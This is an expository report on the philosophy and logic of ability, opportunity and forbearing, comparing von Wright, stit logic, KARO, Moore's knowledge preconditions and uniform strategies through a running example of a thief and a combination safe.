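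In *The Logic of Action*, the next chapter of the book, von Wright asks whether an agent must always do or forbear from one of the four elementary acts: producing, destroying, sustaining or suppressing a given state. He answers that this holds only if the agent is able to do all four. A child who has learned to open a window but not to close it neither closes an open window nor forbears from closing it. Von Wright assumes for the rest of the chapter that the agent has all four abilities, so his logic can't be used to find out who has them.

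The stit version still relies on possibility, although it looks better because the formula for R contains no ◇. The second condition of the deliberative operator requires some history on which i does see to it that p. The equivalence is therefore a useful theorem about ability, but it doesn't explain where an agent's options come from, and we have to list those options before we can say whether anyone is refraining.

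The equivalence also fails for a skilled agent who has no occasion to act. A locksmith in a room where every safe is already open neither opens one nor forbears from opening one, but she can still open safes. Adding "given an opportunity" avoids the counterexample, but then the equivalence defines only what someone can do here and now. Defining the general ability with a conditional has problems too. Suppose we say that someone can open safes if, whenever there is an opportunity, they open the safe or forbear from opening it. If "whenever" expresses the ordinary "if ... then" of logic, the condition is true of everyone who never gets an opportunity, including people with no skill. If the condition is about what they would do given an opportunity, the definition is circular again because it uses "forbear".

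The thief who has one attempt and doesn't know the number raises a different problem. One of his settings opens the safe and the rest leave it shut, so ◇[thief dstit: the safe is open] is true. If he dials 200, a wrong number, it follows that he refrains from opening the safe. He also sees to it that the safe stays shut, because it stays shut on every history his choice allows and opens on some other history. Although he tried as hard as he could to open the safe, stit logic puts him in the same class as a thief who knows the number and walks away.

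Von Wright's own theory does not have this result. His "can" requires know-how, and a man who would fail 999 times in 1,000 does not know how to open the safe. He can dial 417 as easily as any other number, so he forbears from dialling it, but he does not forbear from opening the safe. The theory still has trouble with a similar case. Suppose a thief knows the number of his uncle's safe, and walks past that safe in a warehouse without recognising it. He has the know-how and the opportunity, so on von Wright's definition he forbears from opening it, although it never occurred to him that he could.

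Karpov discusses a case that Randolph Clarke took from J. L. Austin, in which an experienced golfer misses a shot. The golfer could have holed the ball, so if refraining is not doing what one can do, the golfer refrained from holing it. Karpov responds that a golfer always leaves the result partly to chance, and that only carrying the ball to the hole by hand would guarantee it. But if no stroke guarantees the result, then in stit logic the golfer can neither hole the ball nor refrain from holing it. So we must either accept that a golfer who tries and misses is refraining, or deny that skilled golfers can sink putts. Von Wright chose the first, since his notion of ability allows for occasional failure.

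### Stronger kinds of forbearing

Many of these results sound wrong because in ordinary speech "forbear" suggests some awareness. Karpov recalls an old puzzle about a man lying idly on a sofa. Under the weak definition, he refrains from standing up and from everything else he could be doing at that moment. He seems quite different from a policeman who is chasing a young offender and, out of pity, does not shoot.

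Von Wright knew that his definition of forbearing was the weakest of several. In a stronger sense, agents forbear only from what they *know* they can do on the occasion. In a still stronger sense, they must also *decide* not to do it. In the strongest sense, also called "abstaining", they must feel inclined or tempted to do it as well.

Each addition makes forbearing sound more natural, but with each, "can" no longer implies "does or forbears". If an agent can do something, does not do it and does not meet the added condition, then the agent neither does it nor forbears from it. There are such agents for every grade.

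| What forbearing requires, besides being able and not doing it | A thief who can open the safe but neither opens it nor forbears |
|---|---|
| knowing that he can do it on this occasion | He knows the number of his uncle's safe, but doesn't recognise the safe. |
| also deciding to leave it undone | He knows he can open this safe, but takes a phone call and never makes up his mind. |
| also being tempted to do it | He knows he can open it and decides not to, but has no interest in what is inside. |

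A failed attempt is another counterexample to the second line. If the thief decides to open the safe and his hand slips, he has neither opened it nor decided to leave it shut.

We can restore the step by strengthening "can" to match, which is reasonable for knowledge. If an agent *can* do something only when it knows that it can do it on this occasion, then an agent who can and doesn't will always forbear knowingly. But doing something then no longer implies being able to do it. In stit logic, a thief who happens to dial 417 sees to it that the safe is open, even though he didn't know he could. To restore the full equivalence, we have to strengthen "does" as well and count only what agents do knowingly.

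Some stit logicians have introduced a stronger "can" of this kind. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) distinguishes an agent's *causal* ability to see to it that p, ◇[i stit: p], from its *epistemic* ability to do so knowingly. The ignorant thief has only the causal ability. Broersen proposes formalizing epistemic ability as ◇K_i[i stit: p], meaning that it is possible that i knows it is seeing to it that p.

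For the other two grades, strengthening "can" gives absurd results. If forbearing requires a decision, "can" must guarantee that anyone who doesn't do the thing has decided against it. The man on the sofa would then be unable to stand up until he had thought of doing so. If forbearing requires temptation, a thief with no interest in a safe's contents would be unable to open it unless he actually did. Decision and temptation are part of *how* someone leaves a thing undone, and only knowledge is plausibly part of being able to do it.

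### The defence from norms

Von Wright might reply that he never meant to analyse "can" in general. He limited his discussion to the minimum his theory of norms needed, and the weak notion has advantages for that purpose.

Suppose a bank orders a guard to lock the safe at ten. He knows how to lock it and is standing next to it, but he forgets. On the weak definition, he forbears from locking it and so breaks the order. If forbearing required a decision, he would have neither locked the safe nor forborne from locking it, and we would need a third category for forgetting. The same applies if he turns the key and fails to notice that the bolt has not caught. On the weak definition, a guard who has the ability and the opportunity to lock the safe either locks it or forbears, which is what we want if the question is whether he carried out the order.

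Refraining is also useful for stating prohibitions. Belnap held that an obligation must be an obligation to see to something, but not seeing to something isn't generally itself something you see to. As he pointed out, you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but you did not see to that failure either. A prohibition on opening the safe can therefore be stated as an obligation to refrain: you ought to see to it that you do not see to it that the safe is open.

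The equivalence fits one version of the principle that "ought" implies "can" especially well. van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten versions without deciding which is right. If "can" means only that some choice guarantees p, an agent may have a duty to bring it about that 2 + 2 = 4. One version avoids this by also requiring an opportunity, meaning that p may still turn out true or false. An agent then has a duty to see to it that p only if ◇[i cstit: p] ∧ ◇¬p. van Berkel and Lyon suggest that von Wright endorsed something similar. Whether p could be false depends on the moment and not on i's choice, so this condition is equivalent to ◇[i dstit: p]. By the theorem, any agent with such a duty either sees to it that p or refrains from doing so.

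A still stronger version would require the agent to be able to guarantee p and be able to guarantee ¬p. That would rule out some sensible orders, such as "Don't draw a red card" in the card game. The player can obey this order by leaving the card, but no choice guarantees a red one.

The defence works if the question is whether someone did what a norm required. It doesn't settle whether they are to blame, which depends partly on whether the guard forgot to lock the safe or deliberately chose not to. The defence also depends on what "can" means in the definition of forbearing. Von Wright's guard knows how to lock the safe and just doesn't realise it is time to. The bystander from the first section, with a child shut in the safe, has never known the number that opens it. He doesn't forbear from opening the safe on von Wright's account, but on the stit account he refrains from freeing the child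 if he dials 200.

Prohibitions cause less difficulty, even under the stit definition. The bystander can obey an order to leave the safe shut by keeping away from the dial, but to obey an order to open it, he would have to pick the right setting out of 1,000 without knowing which it is.

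## How does skill differ from opportunity?

Suppose a guard locks a thief behind a grille, across the room from a safe. The thief can't open the safe now, but he still knows how. *Act and Ability* explains this with the two senses of "can do" that von Wright's notion of forbearing relies on. The thief has lost the *can do of success*, which concerns this one occasion, but keeps the *can do of ability*, which concerns opening safes as a kind of act.

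Von Wright used the two senses of "can do" to solve a puzzle about preventing. To prevent people from doing something is to make it impossible for them, yet nobody can prevent them from doing what they can't do anyway. So a thief who is prevented from opening a safe apparently both can and cannot open it. Von Wright answers that preventing presupposes the "can do" of ability and removes only the "can do" of success. If a guard breaks the thief's fingers, he may destroy the ability as well, temporarily or permanently. Von Wright calls this *disabling*.

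Von Wright's view seems too strict about lucky agents. Suppose a thief doesn't know that the combination is 417 but is about to dial it by chance, and the guard pulls him away. We would naturally say that the guard prevented the thief from opening the safe, although the thief never had the ability to open it. Von Wright would have to say that the guard prevented only a hand movement, which would have had the safe's being open as a consequence.

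The "can do" of ability doesn't vary from one occasion to the next. According to von Wright, it makes no sense to say that someone has it at noon and lacks it at one o'clock, unless they have learned or forgotten something in between. He denied that testing for an ability by success on most occasions is circular. The test seems to explain "can" as "can on most occasions", but the second "can" is only the "can do" of success. We measure an ability by success, but "she has the ability" doesn't mean "she succeeds". Someone who has learned to open safes can still fail because of an unforeseen obstacle or because another person interferes.

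He also separated ability from skill and capacity. An ability is a *skill* when the activity is complicated enough to require a technique, as opening a safe by touch does and opening an ordinary door does not. A *capacity* is often a second-order ability. For example, an apprentice who can't yet open safes but could learn to has the capacity.

Von Wright's notion of opportunity requires less than the everyday one. By his definition, the thief behind the grille has an opportunity to open the safe, because it is still shut and won't open by itself. This is why von Wright can say that hindering someone from acting is forcing them to forbear. Later writers usually say that the grille takes the opportunity away, and this report uses "opportunity" in that broader sense from here on.

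The philosopher Alfred Mele, in *Agents' Abilities* (2003), makes a different distinction, between a *simple ability* to do something and an ability to do it *intentionally*. An agent has a simple ability to do something if it can do it, intentionally or not, so doing it once is enough to show the ability. The ability to do it intentionally requires more. A thief who doesn't know that a safe's combination is 417 but happens to dial it shows a simple ability to open the safe, though he had no ability to open it intentionally.

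Mele's distinction is not the same as von Wright's. Suppose a locksmith on the phone tells a beginner what to do at every step of opening a safe. The beginner can open this safe intentionally, but he would fail on most other occasions, so he lacks von Wright's "can do" of ability.

### Ability and opportunity in KARO

In *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents*, Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer gave ability and opportunity separate operators. They designed their framework, KARO (knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities), for software agents and robots rather than people. Informally, they followed Kenny in treating an ability as a complex of physical, mental and moral capacities internal to the agent, and an opportunity as something external, often just the absence of anything that would interfere.

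Their language has names for actions. If i is an agent, α an action and p a statement, then:

- A_i α means that i has the ability to do α.
- ⟨do_i(α)⟩p means that i has the opportunity to do α and that p will be true as a result.
- [do_i(α)]p means that p will be true as a result *if* i has the opportunity to do α. It is short for ¬⟨do_i(α)⟩¬p.
- K_i p means that i knows that p.

To say only that i has the opportunity, we write ⟨do_i(α)⟩⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true.

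A KARO model specifies whether each agent has the ability to perform each basic action in each state, and which state would result from the action. If the agent has no opportunity to perform the action, there is no resulting state. Each action has at most one result, so ⟨do_i(α)⟩p implies [do_i(α)]p. Whoever builds the model supplies the abilities and results, so the logic shows what follows from having an ability but doesn't explain why an agent has it.

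The central definitions are:

- PracPoss_i(α, p) = ⟨do_i(α)⟩p ∧ A_i α
- Can_i(α, p) = K_i PracPoss_i(α, p)
- Cannot_i(α, p) = K_i ¬PracPoss_i(α, p)

PracPoss stands for *practical possibility*. Van Linder and colleagues call its two parts the *correctness* of the action for bringing about p and its *feasibility* for the agent. "Can" means that the agent knows that this practical possibility holds. The next table applies the definitions to four thieves, where α is "dial 417" and p is "the safe is open".

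| Thief | A_i α | ⟨do_i(α)⟩p | PracPoss_i(α, p) | Can_i(α, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has steady hands, stands at the dial and knows the number | true | true | true | true |
| Is the same, but his hands shake | false | true | false | false |
| Is the same as the first, but stands behind a grille | true | false | false | false |
| Is the same as the first, but doesn't know the number | true | true | true | false |

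On the second line, ⟨do_i(α)⟩p is true because dialling 417 would open the safe, whether or not this thief is able to dial it. The last thief is practically able to open the safe but doesn't know it, so Can_i(α, p) is false of him. Cannot_i(α, p) is also false of him, because he doesn't know that dialling 417 would fail. "Cannot" is therefore not the negation of "Can", since an ignorant agent may satisfy neither.

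The definition of "Can" also gives Kenny's verdict about an ordinary pack of cards lying face down, where the colours are already fixed. Taking a particular card has only one result, so if it is practically possible to get "red or black" by taking it, then it is practically possible to get red or practically possible to get black. But the player knows only that the card will be red or black, so Can_i(take this card, red or black) is true, while the corresponding statements for red and for black are both false. In KARO the player's ignorance is enough to produce this pattern, whereas Brown and Chellas needed an uncertain result.

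In KARO, an agent with an ability can take the opportunity every time it arises, whereas von Wright required success only on most occasions. A golfer who holes nine short putts out of ten has the ability to hole them by von Wright's standard, but lacks it by KARO's unless the person building the model decides to ignore the misses.

### A plan with two steps

Most plans have several steps. In KARO, α;β means doing α and then β. Suppose the grille is open and a thief plans to cross the room and then dial 417. Only three states matter. He starts at the door in s₀, crossing takes him to s₁, where he is at the dial, and dialling takes him to s₂, where the safe is open.

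For opportunities and results, KARO has the law

⟨do_i(α;β)⟩p ↔ ⟨do_i(α)⟩⟨do_i(β)⟩p

Dialling leads from s₁ to s₂, so ⟨do_i(dial)⟩open is true in s₁. Crossing leads from s₀ to s₁, so ⟨do_i(cross)⟩⟨do_i(dial)⟩open is true in s₀. By the law, the whole plan is therefore correct for opening the safe.

To have the ability to carry out the plan, the thief must be able to cross the room now and to dial *in the state that crossing leads to*. He is able to walk, and his hands are steady in s₁, so A_i(cross;dial) is true in s₀. The plan is correct and feasible, so it is practically possible for him to open the safe. If he knows all this, he can open it in KARO's sense of "can".

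To be able to do one thing and then another, an agent must have the second ability in the state that follows the first action. Suppose a thief can get across only by climbing along a rope, which leaves his hands shaking. He can dial in the starting state s₀ but not in s₁, the state after he crosses, so he can't cross and then dial, even though he has both abilities at the start. Conversely, a thief with numb fingers can't dial now but can warm his hands and then dial.

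An agent can also lose knowledge while carrying out a plan. Van Linder and colleagues call an action *accordant* if, whenever the agent knows beforehand what the action will result in, it still knows this afterwards. If crossing is accordant, a thief who can cross and then dial will know that he can dial once he has crossed. A thief who hits his head on the grille and forgets the number could carry out the plan when he set off, but no longer can when he reaches the safe.

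Now suppose the guard locks the grille. Crossing no longer leads to any state, so there is nowhere to check whether the thief could dial. Van Linder and colleagues considered calling the question meaningless, but this would have required a third truth value besides true and false. They worked out two other rules instead:

- Optimistic: A_i(α;β) ↔ A_i α ∧ [do_i(α)]A_i β
- Pessimistic: A_i(α;β) ↔ A_i α ∧ ⟨do_i(α)⟩A_i β

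The rules agree whenever there is an opportunity for α. When there is none, [do_i(α)]A_i β is true and ⟨do_i(α)⟩A_i β is false, whatever β is. Both results are odd. Van Linder and colleagues imagine a caged lion that is able to eat a zebra but never gets the chance. Under the optimistic rule, the lion is able to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon, while under the pessimistic rule, it is unable to eat a zebra and then do nothing. The same problem arises for the thief.

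| Is the thief able to ... | Grille open | Grille locked, optimistic rule | Grille locked, pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross, then dial? | yes | yes | no |
| cross, then do nothing? | yes | yes | no |
| cross, then fly to the moon? | no | yes | no |

The pessimistic rule also affects plans that repeat a step until something happens, such as "dial the next number until the safe opens". Under this rule, an agent has the ability to carry out such a plan only if it also has the opportunity, so for these plans the difference between ability and opportunity that KARO was meant to capture partly disappears.

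Van Linder and colleagues don't think the odd results are serious, because they never affect practical possibility. If the thief has no opportunity to cross, the plan isn't correct, so it doesn't matter whether we call it feasible. This is a good defence if we want to know what the thief can achieve tonight. But one reason to have a separate notion of ability is to describe agents who lack an opportunity. A gang leader who could bribe the guard to unlock the grille for one of two prisoners would want to know which of them would then be able to cross and dial. Under the optimistic rule, both can count as able, even if one has never touched a safe, and under the pessimistic rule, neither does.

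They do suggest a remedy. Let r(i, α)(s) be the state that results if i does α in s, and let c(i, α)(s) be 1 if i is able to do α in s. They add a function t, which agrees with r whenever there is an opportunity. Where there is none, t still returns some state, roughly the one that α would have led to if the opportunity had existed. The rule becomes

c(i, α;β)(s) = 1 if and only if c(i, α)(s) = 1 and c(i, β)(t(i, α)(s)) = 1

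When the grille is locked, we can let t return s₁, the state in which the thief is at the dial. He is then able to cross and dial, and able to cross and do nothing, but unable to cross and fly to the moon, just as when the grille was open.

A simpler version of the remedy assumes that abilities tend not to change, and lets t return the present state s whenever there is no opportunity. This also removes the absurd results about the moon and about doing nothing, but it gives the wrong answer for the thief who has to climb along a rope. With the grille open, he is unable to climb across and then dial, because his hands would be shaking. With the grille locked, the simpler version evaluates his ability to dial at the door, where his hands are still steady, so locking the grille would make him able to do both. The general version avoids this, but it requires us to know what crossing would do to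 his hands even when he can't cross.

### Power belongs to the agent, opportunity to a place

In KARO, opportunities vary from agent to agent, but *Agents necessitating effects in newtonian time and space* (Broersen, 2018) treats them as features of places. An agent's *powers* depend on the agent and the moment but not on the place, while *opportunities* depend on the place and the moment but not on the agent. For example, from the top of the Dom tower in Utrecht, one can easily drop a stone on the academy building but not on the railway station. This opportunity depends on the spot and the stones lying there, and is the same for anyone who stands there.

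Broersen extends stit logic by representing each power as a set of histories, where an agent with that power can keep the course of events within the set. He represents each opportunity of a place in the same way. An agent has the power to see to it that p if p is true in every history in one of its powers, and a place offers an opportunity for p if p is true in every history in one of its opportunities. This applies Brown's "some option, every outcome" pattern to both the agent and the place. Some of these histories describe what would happen if an agent with this power were in a suitable place, or if someone with suitable powers were in this place, and are not real possibilities.

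An agent is *effective* when it actually narrows the course of events. The set of histories it selects must be both one of its powers and one of the opportunities of the place, so having a power for p in a place with an opportunity for p is not enough. Suppose a thief is good with dials but has never used a cutting torch. The dial of the safe in front of him is jammed, and someone has left a torch beside it. He has the power to open the safe by the dial, and the place offers an opportunity to open it with the torch, but no single way of opening it is both within his power and available there. KARO handles this case more directly, because both parts of practical possibility are about the same named action.

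Even a power and a matching opportunity may not be enough, since Broersen leaves room for further conditions, such as knowing how. He avoids the word "ability" because he takes ability to involve practical knowledge, while his powers involve neither knowledge nor motives. A thief who doesn't know the combination may still have the power, in his sense, to open the safe.

Broersen's logic also has a law that if an agent has the power to have a power, he already has that power. The law concerns a single moment, so it doesn't conflict with von Wright's capacities, which are abilities to acquire abilities over time. An apprentice who could learn to open safes by next year doesn't have the power to open them now, and the law doesn't imply that he does.

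### Is a key in the pocket an ability or an opportunity?

Writers who agree that an agent needs both skill and opportunity still divide the two differently. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2018) uses "capability" for an agent's control over certain basic facts, and reserves "ability" for an agent that has the capability and can, in its present state, influence a change that leads to the outcome. The thief behind the grille therefore has the capability to open the safe but not the ability, whereas in KARO's sense of the word the thief does have the ability.

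In *The Logic of Ability, Freedom and Responsibility*, Oddie and Tichý define opportunity and ability in terms of *strategies*. Something is a strategy for an agent only if the agent can carry it out simply by making the choices it prescribes. Agents have the opportunity to do something if one of their strategies would ensure that they do it. They have the ability if they also have *command* of that strategy, meaning that they would carry it out if they steadily intended to do the thing. A thief who doesn't know the number has the opportunity to open the safe, because "dial 417" is a strategy for him, but he lacks command of it, because intending to open the safe doesn't lead him to dial 417. If his hands shake, he may choose to dial 417 and fail, so "dial 417" isn't a strategy for him and he lacks the opportunity, whereas under KARO's definitions he would lack the ability.

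| Account | What the agent contributes | What else is needed | Name for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Linder and colleagues | ability | opportunity | practical possibility |
| Broersen | power | opportunity of the place | none; effectiveness requires both |
| Dignum and Dignum | capability | influence on a change that leads to the outcome | ability |
| Oddie and Tichý | command of a strategy | opportunity, which includes steady hands | ability |

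Some of these differences are only about words, but the example of hands that shake shows that the boundary between skill and opportunity can move. The same difficulty arises when a thief has the key to a safe in his pocket. If we follow Kenny and ask what is internal to the agent, the key is part of the circumstances. But then a thief who has memorised a combination has an ability, while one who carries it on a slip of paper has only an opportunity, though both will open the safe equally well.

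Broersen says of such cases that someone who steps into a very fast car gains an opportunity to drive fast rather than a power, because powers don't depend on where one is. He thinks glasses also give their wearer an opportunity to see clearly, but he is less sure, because the same question then arises about the eyes and the optic nerves. He doesn't settle this and assumes that we can draw a sensible line. His reason about the car doesn't apply to the key, because the thief leaves a car behind when he walks away but takes the key wherever he goes, just as he does his skill. If powers are whatever an agent has in every place, the key seems to give him a power.

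We might ask instead whether the thief could hand the thing over to someone else. His partner could borrow his key but not his steady hands. By this test, keys, glasses and cars count as opportunity, and steady nerves count as ability. The test fails for knowledge, because the thief can tell his partner the combination, which would make it an opportunity, yet a combination he has memorised is not a feature of his surroundings.

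Under von Wright's test, someone can do a kind of act if he succeeds at it on most occasions without much trial and error. A thief who drops his key down a well can clearly still open safes with keys, because he hasn't forgotten anything. But "opening this safe" is also a kind of act. He passes the test for it if he always carries the key, but once the key is gone he fails every time. Whether he has the standing ability to open *this* safe therefore depends on how often he has the key with him, so even a standing ability depends on the circumstances he is usually in.

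In KARO, whoever builds the model decides whether an obstacle counts as a lack of ability or a lack of opportunity. We can model a thief without his key as able to unlock the safe but lacking the opportunity, or as having the opportunity but lacking the ability. For a single basic action like this, he has no practical possibility of unlocking the safe in either model, because practical possibility requires both ability and opportunity. The choice matters when we ask what he could do in other circumstances.

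An agent's ability is what stays the same as we vary the situation, so what counts as ability depends on which variations we have in mind. Lewis raised the same question about speaking Finnish when he asked which facts to hold fixed. If a guard is about to search the thief's pockets, the thief may lose the key, so the guard should count it as an opportunity. If the owner of an identical safe in the next town, which the same key fits, wants to know whether the thief is a danger, the owner should count the key among the thief's abilities, because the thief will bring it with him. The thief keeps his nerves and training in both cases, which is why they seem to belong to him in a way that the key does not.

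## What must the agent know about its opportunity?

In KARO, a thief who has the skill and the opportunity to dial 417 still can't open the safe unless he knows that dialling 417 would open it. A thief who doesn't know the number knows that some action of his would open the safe, but he doesn't know which one.

### Knowing that there is a way and knowing the way

Philosophers call these two kinds of knowledge *de dicto* and *de re*. Stit logic can express both by changing the order of two symbols, where [i stit: p] is Chellas's operator:

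- K_i ◇[i stit: p] means that i knows that it has some choice that guarantees p.
- ◇K_i [i stit: p], Broersen's formula for epistemic ability, means that i has some choice such that, if i made it, i would know that it was guaranteeing p.

To see the difference, suppose the safe has only two possible combinations, 0 and 1, and the thief must dial one of them, once. Let m₀ be a moment at which the right number is 0, and m₁ a moment at which it is 1.

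| | He dials 0 | He dials 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **m₀: the right number is 0** | open | shut |
| **m₁: the right number is 1** | shut | open |

In logics of knowledge, K_i q is true if q holds in every situation that i cannot tell apart from the actual one. Assume the thief knows which number he is dialling while he dials it. The right number is 0, but he doesn't know this, so he can't tell m₀ from m₁.

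1. At m₀, dialling 0 guarantees that the safe opens, and at m₁, dialling 1 does. So ◇[i stit: open] is true at both moments, and K_i ◇[i stit: open] is true.
2. If he dials 0, he can't tell whether he is dialling 0 at m₀ or at m₁. At m₁ the safe would stay shut, so he doesn't know that he is opening it.
3. If he dials 1, the safe stays shut, so he can't know that he is opening it.
4. He has no other choices, so ◇K_i [i stit: open] is false.

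A thief who knows that the number is 0 can rule out m₁, so when he dials 0, he knows that he is opening the safe. Another thief might suspect that the lock has jammed, in which case neither number would work.

| Thief | ◇[i stit: open] | K_i ◇[i stit: open] | ◇K_i [i stit: open] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the number | true | true | true |
| Doesn't know the number | true | true | false |
| Doesn't know the number and suspects a jam, though there is none | true | false | false |

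K_i ◇ allows a different action to work in each situation the agent can't rule out, while ◇K_i requires a single action that works in all of them. The difference is like that between "everyone has a mother" and "someone is everyone's mother".

### Moore's knowledge preconditions

In *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, Moore (1980) criticised the planning programs of his day for assuming that an agent physically able to perform an action could achieve whatever the action would result in. His example was opening a safe, which also requires knowing the combination. Moore proposed a general condition, that the agent must know what action to take. He thought that adding "the agent knows the combination" to the preconditions for dialling it would be too specific, since other actions would need their own conditions. Making a telephone call requires knowing the number, and pushing a block to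 a certain place requires knowing where the place is.

By his definition, an agent can achieve P by performing a simple action Act if:

- the agent knows what action "Act" describes, and
- the agent knows that performing it will result in P.

"Dial 417" and "dial the combination of the safe" describe the same movement. The thief knows which movement dialling 417 is, but not that it would open the safe. He also knows that the safe would open if he dialled the combination, but he doesn't know which movement that is. So he has no single description that meets both conditions, knowing which movement to make and knowing that it would open the safe.

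According to Moore, we usually know what a description refers to by having a *rigid designator* for it, a term that stands for the same thing in every possible world. "417" is a rigid designator, whereas "the combination of the safe" would stand for 582 in a world where the combination was 582. Moore compared a rigid designator for an action to a computer program, because an agent can carry it out as it stands if the physical preconditions hold.

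This also explains Moore's objection to McCarthy and Hayes, who had suggested that anyone can feasibly dial their own *idea* of the combination. If the combination is 417, anyone who can work a dial can feasibly dial 417. Moore argued that, by their reasoning, anyone who understood dials could open the safe, whether or not they knew the combination.

To carry out a plan with several steps, an agent must know what to do first and know that at each later step it will know what to do next. It doesn't need to know every action in advance. If the thief has the combination written on a piece of paper, he can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling, even though he doesn't yet know the number.

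Reading the paper is what Moore calls a *knowledge-producing* action. Some of these actions are tests, in which the agent observes one thing and infers another. Someone who dips litmus paper in a solution sees only a colour. To learn whether the solution is acidic, they must also know that the litmus paper has been in the solution, and how acidity affects the litmus paper's colour.

People can be sources of information in the same way. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes a card game in which a player who sees another player's move can infer which card she holds if he knows her strategy, but not otherwise. Suppose an accomplice in the bank raises a blind if the number is 0 and lowers it if the number is 1. A thief who knows this arrangement can look at the window and then open the safe. If he didn't know it, he would learn nothing about the number from the blind.

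### Why a strategy must be uniform

The same problem arose in alternating-time temporal logic, where the thief with one attempt counts as able to open the safe under the standard versions. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added operators for knowledge and called the result ATEL. In *Constructive Knowledge*, Jamroga and Ågotnes test ATEL on an example in which a banker sets a code, either 0 or 1, and walks away. A robber then types one number. If it is wrong, the vault door closes and traps him inside.

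In ATEL, any function from states to actions is a strategy. One such function is "wait for the banker to set the code, then type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code is 1". It always opens the safe, so the robber counts as able to open it. Adding a knowledge operator in front doesn't change this result, because the robber knows that this function exists. But he can't follow it, because he can't tell whether the code is 0 or 1.

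Most later logics therefore allow only *uniform* strategies. A uniform strategy s prescribes the same action in any two states q and q′ that the agent can't tell apart, so s(q) = s(q′). *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* builds this in by defining a strategy as a function from the agent's *information* to its alternatives. Jamroga and Ågotnes also assume that agents know which choices are open to them, so the same actions must be available in q and q′. Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that guarantees success.

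To be able to open the safe, the robber needs one uniform strategy that succeeds from *every* state he can't rule out. A uniform strategy that succeeds only from the actual state is not enough. Once the banker has set the code to 0, "type 0 whatever the state" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. If that were enough, the robber would count as able to open a safe he was unable to open a moment earlier, although he has learned nothing about the code. Jamroga and Ågotnes remark that he gets his strategy "magically", just by waiting.

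They distinguish four levels of ability, each of which implies the ones below it.

| What the agent has | A thief who has this much and no more |
|---|---|
| A strategy that it can carry out and knows will succeed | He has the number. |
| Knowledge that some such strategy exists | He is at the dial without the number. |
| Such a strategy, without knowing that it exists | He suspects that the lock has jammed, but it works. |
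| Only the possibility of happening to behave in the right way | He must plan now for a number that the banker has not yet chosen. |

Jamroga and Ågotnes find all four levels useful but consider the top one particularly important and natural. They express it with an operator for *constructive knowledge*, named after the view in mathematics that proving something exists requires constructing it. An agent constructively knows that it can achieve p if it can present a single strategy that achieves p from every state it can't rule out. Their logic therefore evaluates formulas in sets of states instead of one state at a time.

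Strangely, this means that constructive knowledge doesn't always imply truth. Suppose the code is 0, but the robber can't tell which of two codes is set. No single strategy works for both, so in this logic he constructively knows that he has no strategy for opening the safe. But in the actual state he does have one, typing 0. Restricting how formulas may be built avoids such cases.

With several agents, it also matters who knows the strategy. If one robber knows that the first digit is 4 and another knows that the last two are 17, they can open the safe once they talk. If gang members must coordinate without talking, each must identify the same strategy, know that the others have identified it, know that the others know this, and so on. If an outsider can work out a strategy and give the gang instructions, no member needs to have found it.

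### Doing the same thing in different worlds

In the example with two combinations, we described the thief as dialling 0 at m₀ or at m₁. But basic stit logic cannot express that dialling 0 is the same action at both moments. A choice in this logic is just a set of histories through one moment. The histories through m₀ are different from those through m₁, so no choice at m₀ is also a choice at m₁.

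Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, responded by adding *action types* to the logic. A type, such as "dial 0", is something an agent can do at many moments, and each choice at a moment is a *token* of some type. They argued that if ability requires a single action that the agent knows guarantees p, that action must be a type.

The argument depends on what we take the agent's knowledge to cover. Economists distinguish *ex ante* knowledge, which an agent has before taking account of its own choice, from *ex interim* knowledge, which includes the choice it is making. Suppose that K_i expresses only ex ante knowledge. Then even a thief who knows that the number is 0 can't rule out that he is dialling 1, because his knowledge doesn't include what he is doing. So ◇K_i [i stit: open] is false for him, as it is for the thief who doesn't know the number. Since K_i ◇[i stit: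 open] is true for both thieves, neither formula distinguishes them.

Horty and Pacuit's new operator distinguishes a thief who knows the number from one who doesn't. [i kstit: p] is true if the type of action i is performing guarantees p at every moment that i can't tell apart from the actual one. If the thief knows the number, "dial 0" is such a type, so ◇[i kstit: open] is true. If he doesn't, each type fails to guarantee opening at either m₀ or m₁, so the formula is false.

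Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, objected that this solution has serious technical disadvantages. One concerns the requirement that the same action types be available at moments the agent can't tell apart, which corresponds to the condition on available actions in logics of strategies. According to *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019), no finite set of axioms in Horty and Pacuit's logic captures this requirement.

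The alternative is to use ex interim knowledge, as we did in the example. Two situations are then indistinguishable to the thief only if he couldn't tell them apart beforehand and he is dialling the same number in both. With this change, ◇K_i [i stit: open] gives the right answers without types. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* reports that the discussion is still open. We still have to decide which actions are the same, but we now do this through the relation that represents what the agent can distinguish instead of through the labels on the choices.

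We can't leave this decision to the logic. Suppose we label the choices "dial the right number" and "dial the wrong number" instead of "dial 0" and "dial 1". Both types are available at both moments, as Horty and Pacuit require, and "dial the right number" opens the safe at m₀ and at m₁. The thief who doesn't know the number would then count as able to open the safe. To exclude such labels, we need something like Moore's condition that an agent can carry out a description as it stands. Uniform strategies need the same condition, because "type the right code" would be a uniform strategy if we counted it as a single action.

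### Three hours at the dial

Suppose the thief needs ten seconds to try a setting, and a wrong number has no consequences. Trying all 1,000 combinations takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes. If he has three hours, dialling every number in turn is a uniform strategy that he knows will work, but in ten seconds he can try only one number, so no strategy of his is sure to work.

| Time available | Settings he can try | Chance of success if every number is equally likely | Does he have a strategy he knows will work? |
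|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0.1% | no |
| 1 hour | 360 | 36% | no |
| 2 hours, 46 minutes and 30 seconds | 999 | 99.9% | no |
| 3 hours | all 1,000 | 100% | yes |

In the third case, if his first 999 tries fail, he will know the combination but have no time left to dial it. He knows equally little about the combination at the start of every case, so "the thief can open the safe" is neither true nor false until we say how long he has. On a safe with a million combinations, the same search would take about 116 days.

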